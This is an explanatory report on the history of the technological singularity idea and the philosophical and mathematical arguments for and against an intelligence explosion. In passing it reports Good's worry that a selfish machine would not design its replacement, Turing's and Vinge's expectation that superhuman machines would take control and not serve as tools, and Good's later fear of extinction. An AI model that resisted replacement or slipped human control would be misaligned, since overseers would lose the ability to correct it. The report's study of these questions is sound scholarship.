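# The technological singularity: its origins, its critics and the harms they foresee

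## The idea of a technological singularity and its origins

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, the process repeats, and soon humans no longer understand or direct what happens. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, named the break the singularity in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the name in the 2000s. Some critics think the singularity will not happen. Others think it may happen and end in disaster, or that belief in it already does harm.

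### Von Neumann and Turing

The use of the word "singularity" for this idea goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam describes the conversation in a single sentence, in his own words, without dating it or indicating which man said what. The sentence comes straight after a worry of von Neumann's that some future civilisation might lose interest in abstract science.

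Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for a point at which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's political forecasts as a sort of "analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. No function can be extended in this way to an essential singularity, so if Ulam chose his phrase with care, he meant a point where extrapolation from the past fails.

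The remark does not mention machine intelligence, but von Neumann had thought about machines that make better machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his work on automata, which he began in the late 1940s. He was puzzled that artificial machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complex ones. He proposed that automata below a critical level of complexity can make only simpler automata, but that above this level the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that can do more than it can.

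In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another warning Turing gave that year. Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, but he thought that even then we should, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".

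### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had been Turing's statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, where the two men talked about intelligent machines. He published a first version of his argument in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The human baby took billions of years to evolve, but only a million of those years went into its human form. Good reasoned that getting from lizard to baby ought to be mostly a matter of expense, and that a little more money should buy a baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which he meant scientific progress far faster than ever before.

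Good also foresaw obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A very large brain might have the same organisational problems as a very large firm or country. There might also be a ceiling on machine intelligence, in which case he looked to specially bred human geniuses to bring about the explosion. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

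The famous version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, itself included, since people designed it.
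4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Given such a machine, the third step follows almost from the definition, but the fourth does not, because each machine might be only slightly better than the one that designed it. Suppose that the first successor gains ten points of ability and each later gain is a tenth of the one before. The machines would improve forever, but their total gain would never reach twelve points. For an explosion, the gains must hold up or come faster, and Good writes "unquestionably" without arguing that they would. The ceiling he had considered in 1962 was below the level of gifted human beings, so his confidence about it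 does not help much here.

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden remarked that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would not be worth its cost, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. His estimate assumes that more machinery yields more intelligence.

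The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good tend to leave out two parts of his case. One is the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good did not assume that they would already know how. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of such machines, ends its quotation just before this proviso.

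The paper's first sentence is also left out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat reads this as a Cold War idea that nuclear arms, pollution and war had become too much for people to manage, and that only better thinking could save us. Together, the two sentences imply that humanity must quickly build a machine it does not yet know how to control.

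### Vinge's horizon

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first met the idea as a problem in writing fiction. He recalled using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes this recollection and the central passage of his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. Once we create intelligences greater than our own, he wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He argued that this makes realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, and that an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

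Ten years later, Vinge (1993) argued for the idea in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Interfaces between people and computers might grow so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge was confident mainly because hardware was improving steadily, but also because there were several routes. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than creating pure artificial intelligence, since the hardest problems of development have already been solved in human beings.

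Vinge's best analogy for the effect of greater intelligence was the rise of humankind. Other animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection can work, because each attempt is tested in the world. Humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. They would also create more intelligent successors, each in less time than the last, as in the loop Good described. At this point, Vinge held, "our models must be discarded". He thought that von Neumann had meant only normal progress at great speed. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

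The analogy is a good argument that the change would be large and quick, but a weaker one that nobody can say anything about what lies beyond it. Vinge himself discussed what lies beyond later in the same essay, describing superhuman minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows. He did not think they were likely to be anyone's tools, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

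Vinge also did not think governments could stop the singularity. He wrote that if it can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation, he argued, brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. The argument is serious because it does not require bad intentions, since each party can dread the outcome and still have reason to press on. But Vinge did not discuss a ban that the parties could verify, which is the obvious way out of such a race.

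He was more cautious about the technology than his essay's reputation suggests. He granted that machine intelligence might be impossible, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued. He also granted that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which would put the computers of 1993 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If the singularity never came, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The machines would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up. The period would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

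### Three meanings of the word

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits the popularity of the idea to Vinge's essay and then to the writings of Kurzweil and others. Kurzweil, though, uses the term in his own sense. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress itself speeds up. He often measures this progress by the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. By extending the curve of past progress, he predicts a period in which change becomes so rapid that it transforms human life. This period, which he calls the singularity, would be the steep part of a trend that is already under way.

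Good's intelligence explosion is a feedback loop that doesn't require steady technological progress. It could start after fifty years of stagnation if one laboratory built a machine that could outdo its designers. Computing might also get cheaper for fifty years without anybody producing such a machine.

For Vinge, the singularity is the point beyond which we cannot foresee history, because minds greater than ours have begun to shape it. Those minds could be machines or enhanced human beings, and they need not come from a machine redesigning itself.

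The three meanings are often confused, partly because the founders mixed them. Vinge used Good's loop to explain the speed of the change. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and added, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", which anticipates Vinge's horizon. Yet the meanings do not fit together well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued in 2007 that Kurzweil extends his trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, the point where Good expects a sudden upswing and Vinge expects forecasts to fail. The confusion persists. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim in Kurzweil's sense, and it does not imply an intelligence explosion.

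### Working definitions

Accounts of the singularity still share a common form. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded after years of study that all careful accounts combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 collection of essays and rebuttals, Eden, Moor and colleagues had named only the first two and took superintelligence to be implied. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the hypothesis, describes it similarly, as the claim that some quantity grows at an accelerating rate and that this growth results in a discontinuity in human affairs.

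Writers on the singularity differ about which quantity accelerates. For Good it is intelligence, and for Kurzweil it is computation per dollar. Eden lists others who follow economic growth, total output or the flow of energy through complex systems. Acceleration in one of these need not carry over to another. Cheaper computation is not the same as more intelligence, and more intelligence may not make the economy richer if something else holds it back. In the rest of this report, the singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to cause a break in human history. The duration matters because a short burst of acceleration that then fades would leave history much as it was.

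A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, which is nearly the same as Good's ultraintelligent machine. Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are equivalent to human minds but run very fast, from "strongly" superhuman minds, which are qualitatively better. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of doggy living. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence is only about the weak kind.

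In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which is then even better at building AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as what drives the intelligence explosion, the process that is supposed to end in the singularity. They also follow the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in distinguishing a weak form of self-improvement from a strong one. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, as when a program searches for a better layout for a neural network, and the returns eventually diminish. In the strong form, the system improves its own ability to make improvements. Only the strong form would produce the intelligence explosion Good described, but the two are easy to confuse because in both a machine improves itself.

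Eden also warns that singularity scenarios differ in who becomes superintelligent. Writers usually describe the prospect with fear when it is machines, and with hope when it is humans who have merged with their technology. Vinge allowed for both, though he had looked to human enhancement for a safer path and did not find one. Most of the later argument, and nearly all the evidence, concerns machines.

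### Three kinds of critic

Some critics deny that the break will come. The physicist Eric Chaisson is unusual among them because he accepts so much of the hypothesis. As Eden reports, Chaisson measures the energy that flows through systems as different as galaxies, living things and aeroplanes, and finds one long acceleration of complexity. He expects something beyond human intelligence to come next, but he rejects the discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to think this step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". He may be right about the cosmic scale, but the hypothesis concerns people, and a change that is minor on that scale could still end human history. Critics who doubt the acceleration itself pose the greater difficulty for Good.

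Other critics think that the singularity may well happen and be a catastrophe. Good came to share this view, still expecting an intelligence explosion but no longer hopeful about it. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, a copy of which Barrat later obtained from Good's former assistant. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He compared mankind to lemmings and thought international competition would keep us from preventing the machines from taking over.

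The remaining critics object to the belief in a singularity, and their objections apply whether or not one ever happens. Eden mentions an American think tank that called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "innovation killers" and a danger to technological progress and to America's safety, after both had spoken publicly about the risks of AI. In this case the harm comes from fear, which might hold back useful work. Enthusiasm for a singularity could also do harm if it drew money and attention away from present problems.

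## Philosophical arguments against runaway machine intelligence

Good did not fully explain why the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the missing steps as a list of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as great as an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

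1. The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
2. The extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. A lack of ability does not count, since the argument would then be trivially true. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

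David Chalmers has two main arguments for the equivalence premise, which holds that machines will match human intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

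Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods of making intelligence do not produce greater intelligence when we get better at them. Chalmers points out that getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, improving a brain emulation only makes it a closer copy of the brain. But engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so an AI built by programming or machine learning should soon lead to AI+.

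Chalmers supports the amplification premise by turning Good's loop into a mathematical induction. If people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some ratio, it can design a machine that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and so on. This follows only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. With a steady gain of 10 per cent per generation, machines would pass a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation. But Chalmers also considers a case in which the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those machines would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond their starting point.

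### Machine minds and consciousness

Searle and Penrose both oppose the equivalence premise because they doubt that a computer could have a mind like ours. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Searle holds that a system could duplicate all our behaviour and still understand nothing.

Chalmers thinks Penrose and Searle are both wrong, but he also shows that his argument survives if they are right. If the brain exploits unusual quantum processes, engineers could build a machine that exploits them too, since nothing in the argument requires an ordinary computer. He answers Searle by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. A machine with no inner life could still produce a working design for a better machine, which is all the loop of self-improvement requires. Whether machines are conscious matters a great deal for how we should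 treat them, but an explosion in capability could happen either way.

The remaining doubt is that the mind might be something nonphysical that acts on the brain and that no artefact could have. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one.

### No single ladder of intelligence

When Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, two professors at the University of Sydney objected to comparing human and machine intelligence at all. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, point out that AI models outperform nearly all of us at drafting a contract or writing code, yet are hopeless at some things any child can do. They conclude that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence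 as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others.

If there is no scale of intelligence, "AI+" and "AI++" have no clear meaning, and the argument fails before its premises can be assessed. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had made a similar complaint on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies after hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk without defining his terms. Chalmers's 2010 article does define them, but only by assuming that a measure of intelligence exists.

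Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only one capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. He suggests programming ability. If people can build machines that program better than they do, and those machines can do the same in turn, programming ability will explode. Any other capacity that increases with it, such as the ability to do science, will then explode too.

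This is a good reply, but it weakens the conclusion because it leaves open whether a given capacity would improve along with programming. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. The explosion could be uneven, and a machine that lacks a child's common sense might still transform the world through what it does well. The lack of a single scale of intelligence would stop self-improvement only if designing AI depended on abilities in which machines remain weak.

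### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

The AI researcher Toby Walsh accepts more of Chalmers's argument than the title of his paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), suggests. He expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years. He doubted only that it would come from runaway growth, and thought that people might have to painfully program much of it themselves. Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*, although he had made nearly the same arguments himself in 2015.

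Walsh first argues that faster computers need not be more intelligent, using Vinge's example of a dog, which is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. Yampolskiy replies that a dog might learn to play decent chess if somebody could train it for thousands of years. He adds that Walsh's argument is speculation until someone tests it on a simulated dog, though his own reply is just as speculative.

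A better answer to the dog argument is that Chalmers never infers intelligence from speed. He treats the two as independent, and uses fast hardware only to argue that the later steps would follow quickly. By then the machine can already do research, which a dog cannot. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Bostrom's estimate that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a millennium of mental work in a day. The dog argument is good only against people who expect faster chips to produce intelligence on their own.

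Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the theory of intelligence, asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether anybody would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their world speed up together, they notice only that everything outside slows down. People outside see the society's affairs become too quick to follow. For a while they can record events and replay them slowly, but in the end the activity may look to them like random noise. Neither group observes an explosion of intelligence. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Bostrom made a similar point in 2026, when he compared the singularity to falling past the event horizon of a black hole, where everything seems the same as before.

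Hutter's distinction between inward and outward explosions shows that an explosion could do harm even if nobody recognised it. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, and people can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, computers take up more and more matter, and people have to compete with them for it.

Hutter also considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has longer to think about each thing it observes, so it should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much it can learn from limited information, however long it thinks. Speed therefore helps more when a problem needs further thought than when it needs more facts.

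### The human level as a threshold

Walsh sees no reason why growth should run away once machines pass the human level. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught us we are less special than we thought, and that human intelligence is only one region on a range that includes cockroaches and mice. Some people answer that only humans are intelligent enough to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the point in dispute, that we are intelligent enough to start the process. He disputes both the extension premise and the assumption that AI+, once built, would be good enough to continue the process.

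Yampolskiy defends human-level intelligence as the threshold for self-improvement with the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But a laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and laptops do not redesign themselves. In 2015 he made the better point that people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still do not understand how it creates their intelligence. Everitt and colleagues take a more promising reply from the physicist Max Tegmark. People can improve their mental software by learning but cannot replace the hardware that evolution gave them, whereas a machine could redesign both.

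The human level does matter in one respect, because people now build AI and are already making progress. A machine that matches them at this work can add to that progress. This does not show that progress would then run away, and Walsh may be right that the tipping point, if there is one, lies higher. It could also lie lower because, as Chalmers notes, a system far below the human level overall could start the loop if it could improve itself.

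### Improving at a task and improving at improvement

Walsh next argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. He counts this argument among the strongest, and Yampolskiy calls it probably the strongest of the six. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but this had not improved deep learning itself; people had to do that. People are not much good at improving their own ability to learn either. Learning a new task is easier than learning how to learn, and intelligence test scores have risen only slowly over a century. If machines are like us in this respect, the proportionality thesis is false.

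Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. But this does not guarantee that each machine can improve on itself by as much as the last one did, and he concedes that the possibility of further improvement is speculative.

Walsh wrote in 2016 that any improvement to deep learning came from human intelligence. This is no longer quite true, because a model that writes code can contribute to AI research in a way that a speech recogniser cannot. Riemer and Peter, who reject all talk of a singularity, grant that AI models now generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the systems around them. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, according to The Week. Walsh's distinction still stands, because a machine can help with research without making it much faster.

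Riemer and Peter give two reasons for denying that this is real self-improvement. A model's network is fixed after training, so it learns nothing from what it does, and humans initiate every round of improvement. Bostrom also thinks the lack of continual learning is important. He compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day on the job.

Neither reason rules out an explosion. In Good's loop a machine has to design its successor, which it can do without changing itself while it runs. A person who starts each round could also refuse to start it, which is important for control, but approval takes hardly any time. The real delay is the training run, which Riemer and Peter say requires new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous energy. As long as it does, training limits how short the generation time can get.

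### Diminishing returns

Early AI research often solved the easy problems and then stalled, and Walsh suspects that self-improving machines would do the same. Their gains might shrink as in Chalmers's example, so that they improve forever without getting far. The problems might also get harder. Walsh cites the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that scientists need more specialised and complicated theories as they study a natural system such as the mind more deeply, an effect he called the complexity brake.

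Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... keep getting smaller, but their total grows without limit. He is right about the mathematics, and the series does show that diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling. However, the total takes more than twelve thousand terms to pass ten. If each term were the gain from one generation of machines, growth would be much too slow to be the explosion that Good's argument requires.

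Chalmers takes the objection more seriously than the other structural ones, but he thinks small differences in ability can have very large effects. He says Turing's designs led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The comparison is unfair because Turing also had a mathematician's training and other mathematicians' work to build on. It also concerns how much one inventor achieves, while the question is whether each generation of machines can achieve as much as the last.

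Unlike most of the others, the objection from diminishing returns could rule out an intelligence explosion on its own. If returns fall fast enough, self-improvement will slow down too soon to cause an explosion, even if every premise about human-level AI is true. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) calls the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis scientifically implausible. How fast returns fall depends on how research goes, so philosophy cannot settle it.

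### Limits of intelligence

Physics limits every machine, and Walsh adds that complex systems may have limits of their own. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and this pattern suggests that humans can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. This is also an objection to the amplification premise, but it defeats the premise only if the limit is low. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the limit. Walsh sees no reason to think the limit is either near our level or far above it.

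Hutter formalizes the idea of an upper limit on intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He scores every agent from zero to one on its expected performance across all environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. At face value, this limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

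An upper limit on intelligence could still leave room for machines that far surpass us. In noughts and crosses, anybody can learn to play perfectly, and after that more intelligence is no help. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but computing it is so far from feasible that players can keep improving indefinitely without reaching it. Hutter doubts that human beings are near the top of his scale, though he cannot rule it out. He adds that even a tiny advantage near the top might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race.

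### Computational complexity

Walsh's last argument is that the difficulty of some problems grows faster than computers improve. For example, a lock might have 40 on-off switches and open at only one setting, so that a computer has to try them all. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A computer a million times faster can handle about 60 switches, and 80 switches would require one about a trillion times faster.

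If improving AI were a problem of this kind, runaway growth would be impossible even with exponential progress in hardware. Even if each generation were twice as fast as the last, it would handle only one more switch, so progress would be steady rather than explosive.

But nobody has shown that computational complexity is a barrier to runaway machine intelligence. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence does not have to solve unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He also hopes that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits, but this is too optimistic, because they cannot solve undecidable problems either. The people who design AI face the same limits and still make progress. Complexity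 would restrict what a superintelligence could do, but it does not keep machines at or near our level.

### Body, culture and environment

The AI researcher François Chollet went further than Walsh in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that general intelligence does not exist. According to Crivello's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the essay describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and says the environment is currently the bottleneck. A better brain in the same surroundings would not be proportionately better at design, so this argument too attacks the proportionality thesis.

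The most striking evidence in Chollet's essay, quoted by Mind Matters (2018), is that none of the billions of human brains has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. No single brain could build an airliner either, but large companies build them. Chollet could reply that civilisation does the work in both cases, and that it improves itself only gradually. But a machine need not be like a single brain. People could run thousands of copies of it together. It can also take in a great deal of human culture, since, as Riemer and Peter note, AI models train on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

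In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds to Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that most of those problems have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times, it is reasonable to expect heads again. A rule that can learn the bias of any coin is more general than one that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, and a person who can also notice that heads and tails alternate is more general still. Chollet also claims that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, to which Yudkowsky replies that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

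Chollet also mentioned feral children, who grow up without human culture and do not develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that our brains evolved to rely on culture, which was always there. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. It is a good example of a machine that did without our culture, but most science lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, and researchers have to wait for the results of experiments or observations.

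Chollet's claim that the environment limits the growth of intelligence is the part of his case that holds up best. Luuk (2026), a Pfizer researcher, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a physical experiment takes the same time however intelligent the experimenter is, though he grants that this limit is much weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is digital. The environment would therefore slow an intelligence explosion, especially in fields like medicine, but it does not make one impossible.

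Another part of the essay is now out of date. In 2017 Chollet could say that every AI was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" such as playing Go or classifying images. By 2026 even sceptics like Riemer and Peter describe models that draft contracts, write code and explain diagnoses. These models still perform unevenly, but they are not narrow in Chollet's sense.

### The defeaters

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people or machines would choose not to bring it about. People might lose the desire to build AI+, or governments might ban it. The machines might also decline to build their successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they saw that it was not in their interest. Good had worried about the same thing in 1962. Chalmers also considered disasters and shortages, since most feedback loops in nature run out of energy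 or some other resource, but he expected enough energy for many generations of machines.

A believer in the singularity could answer that a singularity requires only one AI+ that is strongly motivated to create something greater. Chalmers agrees that this might be enough if that machine came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

Chalmers was less sure that a government would try to prevent AI+. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not, because trying would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Hutter also considers disinclination the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one.

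## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Diminishing returns to research could slow self-improving machines before they cause an intelligence explosion. To find out how quickly returns would have to diminish to prevent one, economists and computer scientists write the feedback loop as an equation relating the speed of AI progress to AI's current capability.

### The growth equation

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from an equation that many recent models share:

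dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much an increase in capability speeds up progress. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast, which is twice as fast if r is 1.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. A then grows as follows:

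| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 18.9 | 32 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 54.6 | 148 |
| r = 1.2 | 3.1 | 97.7 | 3,125 | infinite |

When r is 1, growth is exponential, and A doubles about every eight months. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so A keeps growing but never becomes infinite. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, and A becomes infinite at the end of them. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity, and this equation has one for every value of r above 1.

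After one year the three systems are still close, at 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, and measures of AI capability are too rough to distinguish them reliably. Four years later, one has reached 32 and another has gone to infinity, so a small error in r can make a forecast badly wrong.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. Researchers usually assume that something would stop the process first, and the equation would then no longer apply. The equation could still be a good description until then, because A passes through an enormous range of values in very little time. With r at 1.2, A takes four years to reach about 3,000 and six more months to reach 100,000. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a strict mathematical singularity. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would be a reasonable approximation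 to a singularity.

The equation also lets A grow without limit, even when r is 0.8, so it cannot describe Chalmers's machines, which never get more than about 21 per cent beyond their starting point. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the simple formula. If we subtract a term that starts out tiny and eventually catches up with the rest, growth levels off. We can therefore use r to determine whether growth accelerates, but not how far it goes.

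### Feeding AI labour back into research

Several recent models derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas growing harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate. With β above zero, the rate falls unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Jones suggested that it did keep growing, because better technology let the population grow.

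People cannot multiply the number of human researchers at will, but they can run more copies of an AI system whenever it becomes cheaper to run. As Ord explains, this changes the equation in four steps:

1. Suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be its efficiency, the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power supplies.
2. If C is the total computing power available for research, the total labour is L = CA.
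3. Putting CA in place of L gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).
4. If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and we are back at the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent on A is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with a fixed number of human researchers, and percentage growth slows down. With AI researchers the exponent is 1.2, and growth becomes explosive because the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the harder ideas. If β were 0.8 instead, r would be 0.8 even with AI researchers, and there would be no explosion.

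Some economists express the same condition using the ratio λ/β. The ratio passes 1 at the same point as Ord's exponent, but the two numbers are not interchangeable. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

The derivation assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. An article from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls this implausible. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them in parallel and combine the results. In the standard models, dividing and combining the work never gets harder, so a lab that goes from a billion to two billion AI researchers gains proportionally as much as one that goes from ten to twenty. If useful tasks run out, λ falls as labour grows, and r could drop below 1 partway through an explosion. The author still thinks that automated research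 will probably produce a technological explosion.

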